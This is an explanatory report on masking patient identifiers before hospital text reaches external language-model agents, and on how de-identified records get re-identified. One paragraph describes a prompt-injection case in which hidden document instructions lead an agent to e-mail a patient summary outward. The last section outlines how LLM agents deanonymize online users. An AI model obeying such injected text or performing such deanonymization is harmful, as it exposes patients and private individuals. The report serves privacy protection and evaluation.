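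### One run, step by step

The mediator first scans Helen Marsh's letter with a detector that runs on the hospital's own computers. A fairly small language model can do this. In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) used two local models to replace the identifiers in over 10,000 customer-service conversations. Both models caught 99% of the identifiers, compared with 56% for Microsoft's Presidio and 65% for a Google service. But the models had instructions to replace every number. In a medical letter that would include drug doses, so a hospital would have to narrow the instructions.

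The mediator then gives each identifier a stand-in, records the pair in the mapping table and sends the altered letter to the model. From then on, it handles every message in both directions. With placeholders, the run might look like this:

| Step | What the model receives or writes | What the hospital's side sends or receives |
|---|---|---|
| Letter arrives | [PERSON_1], record no. [RECORD_1] | Helen Marsh, record no. 4471902 |
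| Agent asks for older notes | Open notes for [RECORD_1] | Open notes for 4471902 |
| Record system replies | [PERSON_1], seen by [PERSON_2] | Marsh, Helen, seen by O. Pryce |
| Agent checks the drugs | Methotrexate, trimethoprim | Methotrexate, trimethoprim |
| Agent books the visit | [RECORD_1] with [PERSON_2], 14 days after [DATE_3] | 4471902 with Dr. Owen Pryce, 23 March 2026 |
| Booking system confirms | Booked: [PERSON_1], [DATE_5] | Booked: Helen Marsh, 23 March 2026 |
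| Agent reports to the doctor | [PERSON_1] will see [PERSON_2] on [DATE_5] | Helen Marsh will see Dr. Owen Pryce on 23 March 2026 |

Li and colleagues tested this loop on MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified US hospital records. An agent received a question and four examples from earlier tasks, then wrote a short program to find the answer. Local software ran the program. Without protection, 78.5% of runs sent at least one protected value, such as a patient number, to the model provider, compared with at most 1% with the mediator.

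Restoration raised the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 5% to 84%, because many queries need the exact patient number.

When the mediator replaced whole fields in the examples instead of only the identifiers inside them, correct answers fell from 84% to 52% with one model and from 77% to 6% with another. The fields also contained the commands and conditions that the agent needed to write its own query.

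To make the booking, the model would have to add 14 days to [DATE_3], which it can't do. *AOHP* (2026) describes a modified version of the Android phone system in which the agent can ask a trusted component to perform an operation, such as a comparison or a change of format, on the real value behind a placeholder. If the result is still sensitive, the agent receives a new placeholder. A hospital could add date arithmetic to the permitted operations, so that the agent would receive [DATE_5] for the new date. The Android version passed all five of its security checks, but the checks covered only one payment app, which the system's developers had built for the test.

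### Placeholders or surrogates?

With surrogates, the model can work out a date for Ruth Calder's visit, but that date, 9 February, is 42 days early. If the hospital sends the letter on 10 March and the agent knows today's date, it may refuse to book the visit because 9 February has passed, or it may pick another day.

*Veil-Then-Reveal* reports a test of this problem on 97 conversations. With shifted dates, a model correctly treated events as past or future in 5% of cases, compared with 73% on the original text. The figure rose to 77% when the software also shifted the current date it gave the model. For an agent, the mediator would also have to shift every date in the calendar and the older notes.

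Placeholders are safer than surrogates for any value that the agent uses to act on a record, unless the hospital takes its surrogates from a range of numbers it never issues. If a fault in the mediator leaves a placeholder such as [RECORD_1] in the booking call, the booking system will probably reject it, and someone will notice. If the fault instead leaves 8305516, the surrogate for Helen Marsh's record number, the system may accept it because it could be another patient's real number.

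Some placeholders work much better than others. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a mediator for agents that work with files and command lines. It keeps the useful parts of a file path, so "marsh_helen_discharge.pdf" might become "[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf" and the agent can still tell that the file is a PDF. It replaces passwords and access keys with realistic false ones. On 200 synthetic tasks, four models succeeded 89.5% to 100% of the time with these stand-ins, 20.5% to 38.5% with ordinary typed placeholders, and only 2.5% with generic labels.

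### How long should a stand-in last?

*Veil-Then-Reveal* uses a new secret key for each session and erases the mapping table when the session ends. Helen Marsh would be called Ruth Calder on Monday and something else on Friday, which makes it harder for the model provider to connect the two sessions. But changing the pseudonyms would cause errors in an agent with memory. If the agent saves a note on Monday that [PERSON_1] is allergic to penicillin, then on Friday the note will seem to describe whichever patient is [PERSON_1] that day. To prevent this, the mediator could restore the real details in each note before storing it and pseudonymize the note again when the agent next reads it.

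Alternatively, the hospital could keep each user's stand-ins the same over time. A doctor's agent could then follow her patients from week to week, while a colleague's agent would use different stand-ins for the same people. The names would have to be restored before one agent could hand a task to the other.

Using the same stand-ins across the whole hospital avoids that step, and a keyed hash can produce them without a shared table. But the provider could then collect everything any agent reads about [PERSON_58213] over several years, and each new fact would make her easier to recognize. The shortest lifetime the task allows is usually best, which for Helen Marsh's discharge is a single run.

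Li and colleagues note that their short-lived stand-ins still reveal how many values of each type a task involves and which mentions refer to the same value. Xia and Park warn that new keys don't prevent someone from linking sessions through details in the surrounding text, such as Helen Marsh's occupation and diagnosis.

### Matching "Dr. Weber" with "Kay Weber"

*Veil-Then-Reveal* ignores only differences in capital letters and spacing, so, like the keyed hash that Maier and colleagues used, it would give these two names different surrogates.

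A mediator can do better by comparing the parts of each name. Along with its benchmark, *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* presents pii-roundtrip, software that compares surnames, first names, initials and gender, and gives an ambiguous mention its own placeholder. If a file mentions both Kay Weber and Jonas Weber, a bare "Dr. Weber" would become [PERSON_3]. The agent then can't tell which doctor wrote the prescription, but it won't name the wrong one.

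An early version of pii-roundtrip merged people who shared a surname, so a landlord and a tenant became the same party to a contract. Its developer, Vladimir Beskorovainyi, considers this error worse than a leak because a user is unlikely to notice it. Hospitals can reduce the risk by matching database entries on patient and staff numbers, so that only names in free text require guesswork.

Two different names can also receive the same surrogate by chance. In a test on 10,000 documents, an earlier tool called Preempt reused 875 surrogates for different names and restored only 73% of the names it had replaced. *Veil-Then-Reveal* picks another surrogate if the first is already taken, and had no such collisions.

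### Where the mapping table sits

The mapping table has to be somewhere the mediator can reach and the model can't. Xia and Park describe three places for the mediator. They prefer the harness, the software that runs the agent by sending prompts to the model and carrying out its tool calls. There, the mediator can alter a tool's result before the model receives it and restore a value just before the next tool runs. A mediator in the file system covers only files. The third option is a network gateway through which all requests to the model pass. It can catch names that other checks missed, but it can't easily restore values for a tool that runs elsewhere.

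The rule-based version takes about 14 millionths of a second per turn, so speed is not an obstacle. An optional local language model, which looks for sensitive details that the rules miss, takes about 0.7 seconds.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an engineering post from November 2025, puts the table in the MCP client. MCP is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and the client is the part of the agent's software that communicates with the tools. In the post's example, an agent has to copy customers' contact details from a Google spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. The agent writes a short program to do the copying instead of reading each row and typing it out again.

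The client intercepts the rows and replaces the personal data. If the agent prints a row to check the data, the agent sees [EMAIL_1], [PHONE_1] and [NAME_1]. When the program sends the row to Salesforce, the client looks up the real values and restores them. The contact details therefore travel from one service to the other without passing through the model. An organization can also use the client to set fixed rules about where data may go.

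This suits jobs where the agent moves data without needing to understand it. It would help with Helen Marsh's booking but not with the summary of her letter, because the model has to read the letter to summarize it. The post includes no test results. Its example leaves each customer's Salesforce record number visible, and anyone who can search that database can use it to identify the customer.

Salesforce has stopped masking data for its agents. Its *LLM Data Masking* explains that masking caused delays and interfered with planning and tool calls, and that many customers reported less accurate answers. The company now relies on access controls and on agreements that forbid model providers from keeping customer data. It still offers masking for simpler features, such as suggested replies.

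### LOPSIDED: replacing only some details

Most mediators try to replace every identifier they find. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (Serenari and Lee, 2025) describes LOPSIDED, a research design that leaves a detail alone if changing it would spoil the answer. If a user asks for the population of Chicago, changing the city to Los Angeles would give the wrong population. But Helen Marsh's name can be replaced in a question about drug interactions because it doesn't affect the answer.

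A small model on the user's device selects what to replace, chooses the surrogates and stores each original with its surrogate. Serenari and Lee trained it on examples written by GPT-4o, a much larger model. When the answer comes back, a second local model rewrites it with the original names. This model was trained on pairs of answers, one to the original question and one to the altered version, so it can do more than swap one word for another.

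Serenari and Lee tested LOPSIDED on 866 real questions to ChatGPT. Three graduate students judged whether each of the 1,195 names, places and organizations in the questions mattered to the answer. LOPSIDED sometimes left in details it should have replaced. Its rate for these privacy errors was 8%, compared with 3% for an earlier system called Hide and Seek. But it made only a fifth as many errors of the opposite kind, replacing details that mattered.

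The 8% understates how much the provider learns. The students judged that 748 of the 1,195 details mattered, including 228 people's names, and LOPSIDED is supposed to leave all 748 visible. Restoring the original details can also make an answer false. In one of Serenari and Lee's examples, the software replaces Palo Alto with San Jose in a question about the weather, then changes the name back in the answer. If it is sunny in San Jose and raining in Palo Alto, the user is told that Palo Alto is sunny. Serenari and Lee used only the first message of each conversation, so their study provides no evidence about agents that work in many steps.

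### A benchmark in Russian and English

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* is one of the few studies to measure both how many identifiers a tool misses and how many stand-ins it can turn back into the originals. Beskorovainyi, who ran the benchmark, also built pii-roundtrip, one of the competing tools he tested.

He compared it with five open tools and a set of simple pattern rules. The final test used 1,000 synthetic documents in each language, including contracts, business letters and medical discharge summaries. Russian documents contained an average of about 30 values to hide, and English ones about 26. The program that generated the documents added typos and unusual number formats to about two-fifths of them.

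| Result | Russian | UK English |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a whole value still visible, best existing tool | 61% | 58% |
| The same, pii-roundtrip | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents with any part of a value still visible, pii-roundtrip | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Name placeholders restored correctly, pii-roundtrip | 94.6% | At least 99% |

The existing tools did badly partly because the test was hard. In documents without added errors, the best tools left a value visible in 41% of the Russian documents and 38% of the English ones. The best Russian tool, pii-guard, also has no category for organizations. If organizations are not counted, the share of all documents in which it left a value visible falls from 61% to 32%.

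pii-roundtrip contains no new detection model. It combines pii-guard with GLiNER Guard, the best existing tool for English, and adds rules that recognize valid identity and bank numbers. Once it has found a name, it also replaces every other mention of it, including in later messages. This helps because GLiNER Guard often replaced a full name in the text but missed a shorter form or the signature.

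In the restoration test, two small local models each wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 documents per language. Across the 760 English answers, pii-roundtrip correctly restored all but one placeholder.

Russian was harder because names change their endings with their role in the sentence, so the software has to choose the right form. It often made surnames plural, like writing "the Marshes" instead of "Marsh" in English. About a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one wrong name. Beskorovainyi checked all 289 failures by hand and traced 188 to word-ending rules borrowed from pii-guard. The scoring methods from his earlier tests counted plural surnames as correct and would have put restoration of all Russian placeholders at 99.8% or more.

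The low leak rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because Beskorovainyi had tuned pii-roundtrip on six earlier sets from the same document generator and the other tools had not been tuned on them. His rules for recognizing identity numbers also share code with the generator, so he calls the results for those numbers "close to circular". However, he published the final documents and scoring rules before the test and committed to reporting the result whatever it was.

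The gain was smaller on English texts from another source, where pii-roundtrip left a whole value visible in 0.9% of texts and GLiNER Guard in 4.0%. These texts were shorter, and GLiNER Guard had been trained partly on the same collection. Nobody has yet tested pii-roundtrip on real documents, and the benchmark involved no tool calls.

### What goes wrong in agents

#### Altered and invented placeholders

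Models don't always copy a placeholder exactly. In the benchmark, one model altered 63 placeholders in its English answers. pii-roundtrip restored them all because it tolerates changes such as missing brackets and added words. pii-guard uses longer tags and is stricter. In an earlier round, it lost 29 tags in a single answer because the model had left out a closing slash. Tolerating such changes is useful in a letter, but in a tool call, a wrong guess about which placeholder the model meant could open another patient's record. For tool calls, the mediator should probably return an error and let the model try again.

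A model may also leave out a stand-in. *Veil-Then-Reveal* restored the original value for every stand-in that appeared in a model's output, but three small models repeated only 42%, 49% and 80% of the stand-ins. Such omissions may not matter in a summary, which may not need every name, but a booking is useless if it leaves out the patient.

Models sometimes invent placeholders too. In the benchmark, one model wrote 106 that pii-roundtrip had never issued, while the other invented none. Many of the saved examples were [ORG_2], in replies that referred to an organization the document didn't name. Before Xia and Park's mediator restores a placeholder, it checks that the placeholder is in the table, has the right type and refers to something the agent may use. It rejected all 64 invalid requests that Xia and Park constructed.

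None of these checks would detect a valid placeholder for the wrong person. If the agent tries to book a visit for [PERSON_2], the mediator will pass on Dr. Pryce's name as the patient. Separate placeholder types for patients and staff would prevent this mistake, but not a mix-up between two patients.

#### Links, files and images

A record number can also appear in a web link or a file name, and a name may be split across fields, with "Helen" in one and "Marsh" in another. Xia and Park planted 852 passwords and access keys in 200 synthetic sessions and split 200 of these secrets into pieces. Ordinary placeholders hid the secrets that were left whole, but anyone could reassemble all 200 that were split. When the mediator also tracked fragments during the session, none leaked.

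Agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen receive screenshots, which may show names and faces. In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted private details in 28 phone tasks and scored how much of them the screenshots revealed. The score was 0.766 without protection and 0.752 when the software replaced only text. It fell to 0.268 when the software also covered images and other content that the task didn't need, though this made the agent less reliable. *CAPED* uses the same placeholders in the instructions and on the screen, so an agent that has to message [PERSON_1] can find that label in the contact list. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) describes a similar method, a memory that gives each person the same replacement in successive screenshots.

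#### Names that come back from a tool

After the mediator restores Helen Marsh's name for the booking system, the system's confirmation will probably contain the name, and error messages can too. The mediator therefore has to check every reply, at least for the real values already in its table.

Li and colleagues measured this kind of leak with a shopping agent that reused searches from earlier tasks. When they masked the stored searches but didn't check the search tool's replies, 6% of runs leaked a protected value with one model and 23% with the other. A mediator that checked the replies and replaced whole fields reduced both figures to 0.7%. The more selective version, which had worked much better on the hospital records, leaked in 7% and 12% of runs because its detector missed some values. Without hints about where private details appear in shopping data, it leaked in 89% of runs with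 the first model. A hospital would need to test its detector on each connected tool's replies as well as on letters.

#### Names restored for the wrong recipient

Restoration also creates a risk, because an agent can cause the mediator to disclose a name that the agent never received. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that lead the agent to e-mail a summary about [PERSON_1] to an outside address. A mediator that restores names in every tool call will fill in "Helen Marsh" before the message is sent. Xia and Park acknowledge that their system can't stop such attacks.

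The hospital can limit the damage by deciding in advance which tools may receive which real values. The booking system would get the real record number, while e-mail sent outside the hospital would contain only placeholders. The Android design also requires the user's consent before sharing sensitive files or filling in payment details.

Another safeguard is to remove details that a tool doesn't need. *ToolMinimize* (Wenbiao Li, 2026) describes software that deletes or generalizes them before a call goes out. On 307 calls by three language models, it reduced a measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92%, and the calls still contained what the tools required. If the agent added Helen Marsh's diagnosis to the booking request, software like this could remove it before the mediator restored her record number.

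## How often can de-identified health records be traced to patients?

Re-identification means working out which person a de-identified record describes. In published tests on health data, attackers have re-identified as few as 2 records in 15,000 and as many as 18 in 20. Most of the difference comes from how much detail the data's owner left in the records and how much the attacker already knew.

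### The governor and the voter list

In May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital. The state's Group Insurance Commission had released records of about 135,000 patients to researchers. It had deleted names and addresses but left each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived. The list gave the same three details for 54,805 named voters.

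*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) quotes the usual account of what followed, by the law professor Paul Ohm. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent the governor his diagnoses and prescriptions.

The match worked because there are far more combinations of these details than people. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays give 365,000 combinations for the 54,805 voters. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used the 1990 census to estimate that ZIP code, sex and birth date single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. With county instead of ZIP code, her estimate was 18%.

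Sweeney's 87% is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He couldn't fully explain the difference because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that the 1990 figures by ZIP code grouped ages too coarsely. He also found that identifying people this way depends mostly on knowing their exact birthday. If only the year of birth is known, combining it with ZIP code and sex singles out 0.2% of people.

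Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, disputes the Weld match itself. The voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so an unlisted man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. If n men of Weld's age lived there, the chance that none of the others shared his birthday was

(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, which gives a 62% chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday. This figure understates the strength of Sweeney's identification, because she had already used the voter list to rule out the registered men. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of Cambridge's adults were missing from the list. If that held for men of 50, about 61 were missing, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday was about 85%.

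His better argument is that the attack didn't need the voter list. The press had reported when Weld entered hospital, which tests he had, and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who knew those facts could have found Weld's record. The case is therefore better evidence of what an acquaintance can do than of what a stranger can do with a public register. Helen Marsh's colleagues at the port, for example, know which week she was away and might use that to find her record.

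Sweeney's team later tried to identify volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of health and genetic data. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles the team examined gave a birth date, sex and ZIP code, and that it named 241 of those (42%). The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's lab, puts the share of correct names at 84% to 97%. Safe Harbor would have removed the full birth dates and ZIP codes this attack depended on.

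### Can useful data be anonymous?

In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), Ohm argued that "data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner, and El Emam, a health data researcher, replied in *Dispelling the Myths Surrounding De-identification* (2011) that anonymization "remains a strong tool". The two positions are closer than they sound, because Ohm denies that useful data can be perfectly safe, and HIPAA never required it to be. The two sides disagree about how large the remaining risk is.

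El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, looked for every published attack that had actually re-identified someone. They found 14, of which six involved health data:

| Attacker | How the owner had treated the data | Patients re-identified |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeney (the Weld case) | Removed names and addresses | 1 of 135,000 |
| US researchers | No proper de-identification | 79% of 550 |
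| Expert witness in a US court case | Released only cancer type, ZIP code and date of diagnosis | 18 of 20 |
| Canadian broadcaster | Removed direct identifiers, possibly more | 1, total not reported |
| Canadian researcher | Removed direct identifiers | 1 of 3,510 |
| Researchers working for HHS | Followed Safe Harbor | 2 of 15,000 |

El Emam and colleagues put the average success rate on health data at 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 74%. This is almost exactly the simple average of the five known rates, so the 20 cancer patients count as much as the 135,000 in Massachusetts. Pooling all the patients gives about 456 of 154,080, or 0.3%. Neither figure describes a typical risk. Sweeney was looking for one man, so 1 in 135,000 doesn't measure how many others she could have identified.

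Only the last attack in the table used health data that met a recognized de-identification standard. The researchers bought access to a commercial database of named people and searched it for matches to about 15,000 hospital admission records of Hispanic patients. The hospital system then checked the suspected matches against its own files and confirmed two, or 0.013% of the records.

The review supports half of the reply to Ohm. The famous successful attacks used poorly treated data, but a single test can't establish that properly treated data are safe. El Emam and colleagues say the evidence is insufficient to judge de-identification. They also suspect that unsuccessful attacks and successful criminal ones often go unpublished. Some of them also had a commercial interest. In their *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics, and that all four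 authors did consulting work on de-identification.

*Re-Identification Attacks*, a later review of 220 papers by Henriksen-Bulmer and Jeary, reports a "worryingly rising number" of successful attacks. But organizations were also releasing more data, so the rising count doesn't show that any given record became easier to identify.

#### Estimates from the census

*Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, by Benitez and Malin, calculates the risk without staging an attack. It first assumes the worst case, in which an attacker has a complete list of a state's residents. Under Safe Harbor, which the paper takes to leave only year of birth, sex, race and state, between 0.01% and 0.25% of a state's population would be vulnerable. HIPAA also allows a less strict form, the limited dataset, for researchers who sign an agreement. This keeps the full birth date and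 the county, which raises the vulnerable share to between 10% and 60%.

Real attackers have less detailed lists to match against health records. In Ohio, the details in a limited dataset single out 18.7% of residents, but the state's voter list gave only county and year of birth, which single out just 0.002%. With Safe Harbor data, an attacker could expect 1,431 correct matches using North Carolina's free voter list, but only about one using West Virginia's, which cost $17,000.

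Malin also co-wrote the review, so the reassuring evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers. The bigger weakness is that Benitez and Malin considered only demographic details, while a health record must contain more than those to be of much use to a doctor.

#### A field test with other details

In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify people by using details beyond demographics. Their data came from a study of air and dust in 50 Californian homes, and the records also described each house, including its rooms and the year it was built. One group of researchers acted as attackers and tried to identify the participants from a version of the data that complied with Safe Harbor. They also used property tax records, which cost $35 for one neighborhood, and a website that sells personal information.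 A second group, which had the participants' names, scored the attempts.

In that neighborhood, Atchison Village, the attackers correctly named 8 of 32 participants (25%) and found the addresses of 9. When the scorers replaced exact birth years with ranges of 10 or 20 years, the attackers named only 1 of 32.

The numbers are small, the data weren't patient records, and the attackers had some advantages. Earlier publications had revealed which communities took part, and the attackers held two preliminary rounds with the scorers before settling on a method. Even so, the test exposes a gap in the census estimates, because Safe Harbor's list doesn't mention the number of bedrooms in a house.

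The two sides also disagree about what counts as harm. Barth-Jones stresses that an attacker can rarely be sure of a match, because people move, and registers contain errors and always leave someone out. Sweeney and colleagues answer that a wrong match can hurt people too. Suppose an attacker narrows a set of genetic records to seven named people, six of whom have a raised risk of cancer. Anyone who sees the list will suspect all seven, so uncertainty protects people only if readers take it into account.

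### Attacks on clinical text

Most of this research concerns tables, and so does newer work. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, which draws on a search of the literature up to November 2024, focuses on tables because hospitals keep most of their data that way.

Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, discuss letters and notes instead, and give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken lift. They consider the risk of re-identification very low when researchers read de-identified text inside a secure data environment. But part of the protection comes from the environment, so their conclusion doesn't extend to text that a hospital sends to an outside model provider. They also cite a study of Edinburgh discharge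 summaries, which found that a patient is easier to identify from several linked records than from one. An agent that opens Helen Marsh's older notes creates such a set of linked records.

#### DIRI: matching notes to patient profiles

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a program to match masked notes to patients. The attacker has a profile of each patient, with details such as birth date, sex, address and record number. One neural network converts a note into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a profile. Training adjusts both networks so that a note's numbers resemble those of the right patient's profile. Given a new note, the program picks the profile whose numbers match best.

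The notes came from heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Morris and colleagues masked them with three de-identification tools, gradually increasing the amount of masked text. With almost nothing masked, the program picked the right patient about 90% of the time. The best tool, ClinicalBERT, reduced this to 9% after masking everything it flagged as an identifier, over a fifth of the text. Random guessing among several thousand patients would succeed well under 0.1% of the time.

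The 9% is higher than a hospital should expect for an ordinary note, because Morris and colleagues picked notes with many identifiers near the beginning. An early version of their attack used the first note on file for each patient and was right only 5% of the time. The attacker also needs the profiles and tens of thousands of other notes masked by the same tool, and must know which patient each of those notes describes. A hospital employee might have all this, unlike a stranger who finds one letter.

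Quasi-identifiers, rather than missed names, may explain some of the 9%. Morris and colleagues examined heavily masked notes that the program had still matched correctly, and attributed about half of the matches to quasi-identifiers. The program matched one patient by age, sex and city of origin, a combination nobody else in the database shared.

#### Guessing six facts about a patient

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker less information. They argue that a person's identity shapes the whole note, including the diagnosis and remarks about daily life, so deleting the birth date and ZIP code leaves other traces of it. In their example, a note about a pregnant patient who loves dressage still reveals that she is an adult woman and suggests that she lives in a wealthy area.

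They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and removed the identifiers with a rule-based tool called Philter. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to infer six facts from what was left:

- the patient's sex
- the borough, or an "other" category
- whether the area's income was above or below the median
- whether the patient had public or private insurance
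- the year of the note
- the month of the note

The model inferred sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. It did better than chance even for the month, the hardest of the six to infer.

To name a patient, the simulated attacker looks up everyone in a patient database who fits the six guesses and picks one of them at random. The chance of success is

chance that the group includes the patient × 1 / number of people in the group

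For example, if the group included the right patient 20% of the time and held 100 people, the chance would be 0.2 × 1/100, or 0.2%. The attacker can accept several possible answers for a fact, such as both Brooklyn and Queens, which makes the group larger but more likely to include the patient. Jiang and colleagues tried every combination of such settings, and the best gave a 0.34% chance of naming the patient. An attacker who always guessed the most common answers reached at most 0.0091%, so the model's guesses made success about 37 times as likely.

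Jiang and colleagues call 0.34% conservative, because a real attacker could use social media to choose within the group instead of picking at random. But they also assumed that the attacker has a complete database of the patients. That database would have to record insurance and the dates of notes, which no voter list does. An insurer, a hospital employee or someone who bought stolen records might have one.

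The rate also depends on how many people the database covers. The attack involved about 17,000 patients. If the database covered ten times as many similar people, each group would be about ten times as large and the attack would succeed about a tenth as often. Jiang and colleagues overlook this when they apply 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and conclude that over 800,000 people would be exposed.

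#### What does a diagnosis reveal?

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much of the information about a patient's borough comes from the diagnosis alone. They measured this by AUC, which is roughly the percent chance that the model gives a higher score for Brooklyn to a randomly chosen patient from Brooklyn than to one from elsewhere. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

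| What the model read | AUC for the patient's borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50.00 |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| De-identified note | 78.35 |
| Original note | 82.78 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the small gap between the last two rows that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share, but the test doesn't support so broad a claim. It measures how well a model can guess one of six areas. Removing a name barely affects that guess, even though the name in the original note identifies the patient outright. Philter may also have missed some street or clinic names, as other detectors did in Texas, which would raise the score for the de-identified notes.

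The result for diagnoses is more convincing, although the effect is small. A diagnosis gives some indication of where a patient lives because illness varies with age and income, which differ between neighborhoods. A hospital can't remove this information without removing the diagnosis.

### Who bears the risk?

An average re-identification risk of 0.34% can describe very different situations. Among 10,000 patients, each might face a 0.34% risk, or an attacker might be certain to identify 34 of them and have no chance with the rest.

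The risk of re-identification varies with age. About 1,000 men aged 20 lived in Weld's ZIP code, which is near two large universities. Barth-Jones calculates that only about 6% of them had a birth date that no other man in the ZIP code shared, compared with about 62% of the men aged 50. Golle found that across the country the risk is lowest around age 20 and rises rapidly after 50, so he advises much greater care with older people's medical data.

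A rare disease has a stronger effect. Suppose Jiang and colleagues' model correctly places Helen Marsh in a group of 300 women. The formula gives her a risk of 1 in 300 because it assumes the attacker picks at random. But her letter still contains "Takayasu arteritis". If the attacker's database includes diagnoses, she is probably the only one of the 300 with that diagnosis. A woman with high blood pressure in the same group might share her diagnosis with a hundred others.

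According to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, HHS considered setting a maximum probability of identification, such as 1%, when it wrote the HIPAA rule, but decided this would be premature. The average of 0.34% would be below such a limit, but the risk for Helen Marsh's letter would probably be above it. Benitez and Malin mention that some researchers measure the risk to the most vulnerable record in a dataset. Limiting that risk would better protect patients like her.

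### Why the rates can't be ranked

The 26-fold difference between the 9% from Weill Cornell's notes and the 0.34% from NYU's is not a reliable measure of their relative safety. Jiang and colleagues got 0.34% with Philter, but when Morris and colleagues tested Philter, it protected patients less well than ClinicalBERT, the tool that produced the 9%.

The rates differ mostly because the attackers were different. The Cornell attacker could check notes against exact birth dates and addresses, and the notes were selected because they were rich in such details. The NYU attacker had only six broad facts and had to pick at random among everyone who matched. Sweeney's 25% came from an attacker who knew which neighborhood to search and had details of the houses. The 0.93% that Maier and colleagues reported for masked e-mails came from an attacker who was matching the same person across messages and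 didn't need to identify them.

Re-identification rates can be compared when the attacker, the notes and the database stay the same and only the de-identification changes. Morris and colleagues suggest that hospitals use DIRI in this way, masking more text until the program identifies fewer than 1% of patients. ClinicalBERT had already masked a fifth of the text in their own notes, and reaching that target would have required masking more. A rate below 1% would also measure protection only against DIRI, not against a colleague of the patient or an agent with web search.

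## Can an AI agent work out who a pseudonymized record describes?

An agent can often name the person behind a pseudonymized text if the public web contains enough of the same details. It can also match a pseudonymized record to a named one when it has both, and some agents do this without being asked during ordinary work. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, online posts and small tables, so it applies only indirectly to hospital letters.

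### Inferring, linking and naming

Attribute inference means working out an unstated fact about a person. An agent could infer from Helen Marsh's letter that she lives near a large port, because harbor pilots work there. Linkage means connecting records. If two pseudonymized letters each describe a harbor pilot with Takayasu arteritis, an agent could conclude that they are about the same patient without knowing who she is. To name her, it has to connect the letters to a source that contains her name, such as a staff list or a news article.

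Language models were already good at inferring personal attributes in 2023. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had models infer facts such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and their top three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. People doing the same work cost about 100 times as much and took about 240 times as long. Jiang and colleagues later got a much smaller model to infer similar facts from de-identified hospital notes.

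Knowing someone's city and income still leaves thousands of candidates. An agent with web search can narrow these down by looking for people who fit, reading about them and ruling out those whose details conflict with the record.

### Matching online accounts to people

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers, which they couldn't have done with truly anonymous people. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed the user's name, web links and account names. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

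Lermen and colleagues also built a method that compares two fixed collections of profiles without searching the web. It has four stages:

1. A language model extracts telling facts from each person's posts, such as their job and interests.
2. Software finds the profiles in the other collection whose facts are most similar.
3. A stronger model compares the likeliest candidates and picks one, or none.
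4. The model rates its confidence, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen level.

In the last stage, an attacker can accept fewer matches to make them more reliable. Lermen and colleagues tested the method on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners each had an account in a set of about 89,000 on Hacker News. They compared it with an older technique that needs structured data, such as lists of employers and programming languages.

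| Method | People found when 90% of matches are right | People found when 99% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Older technique | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| First two stages | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

People who write more are easier to identify. In a test on Reddit users who discuss films, the method linked 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Its success rate fell only slowly as the number of accounts searched grew. With 90% of its matches correct, the method identified 68% of people among 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55% among 89,000.

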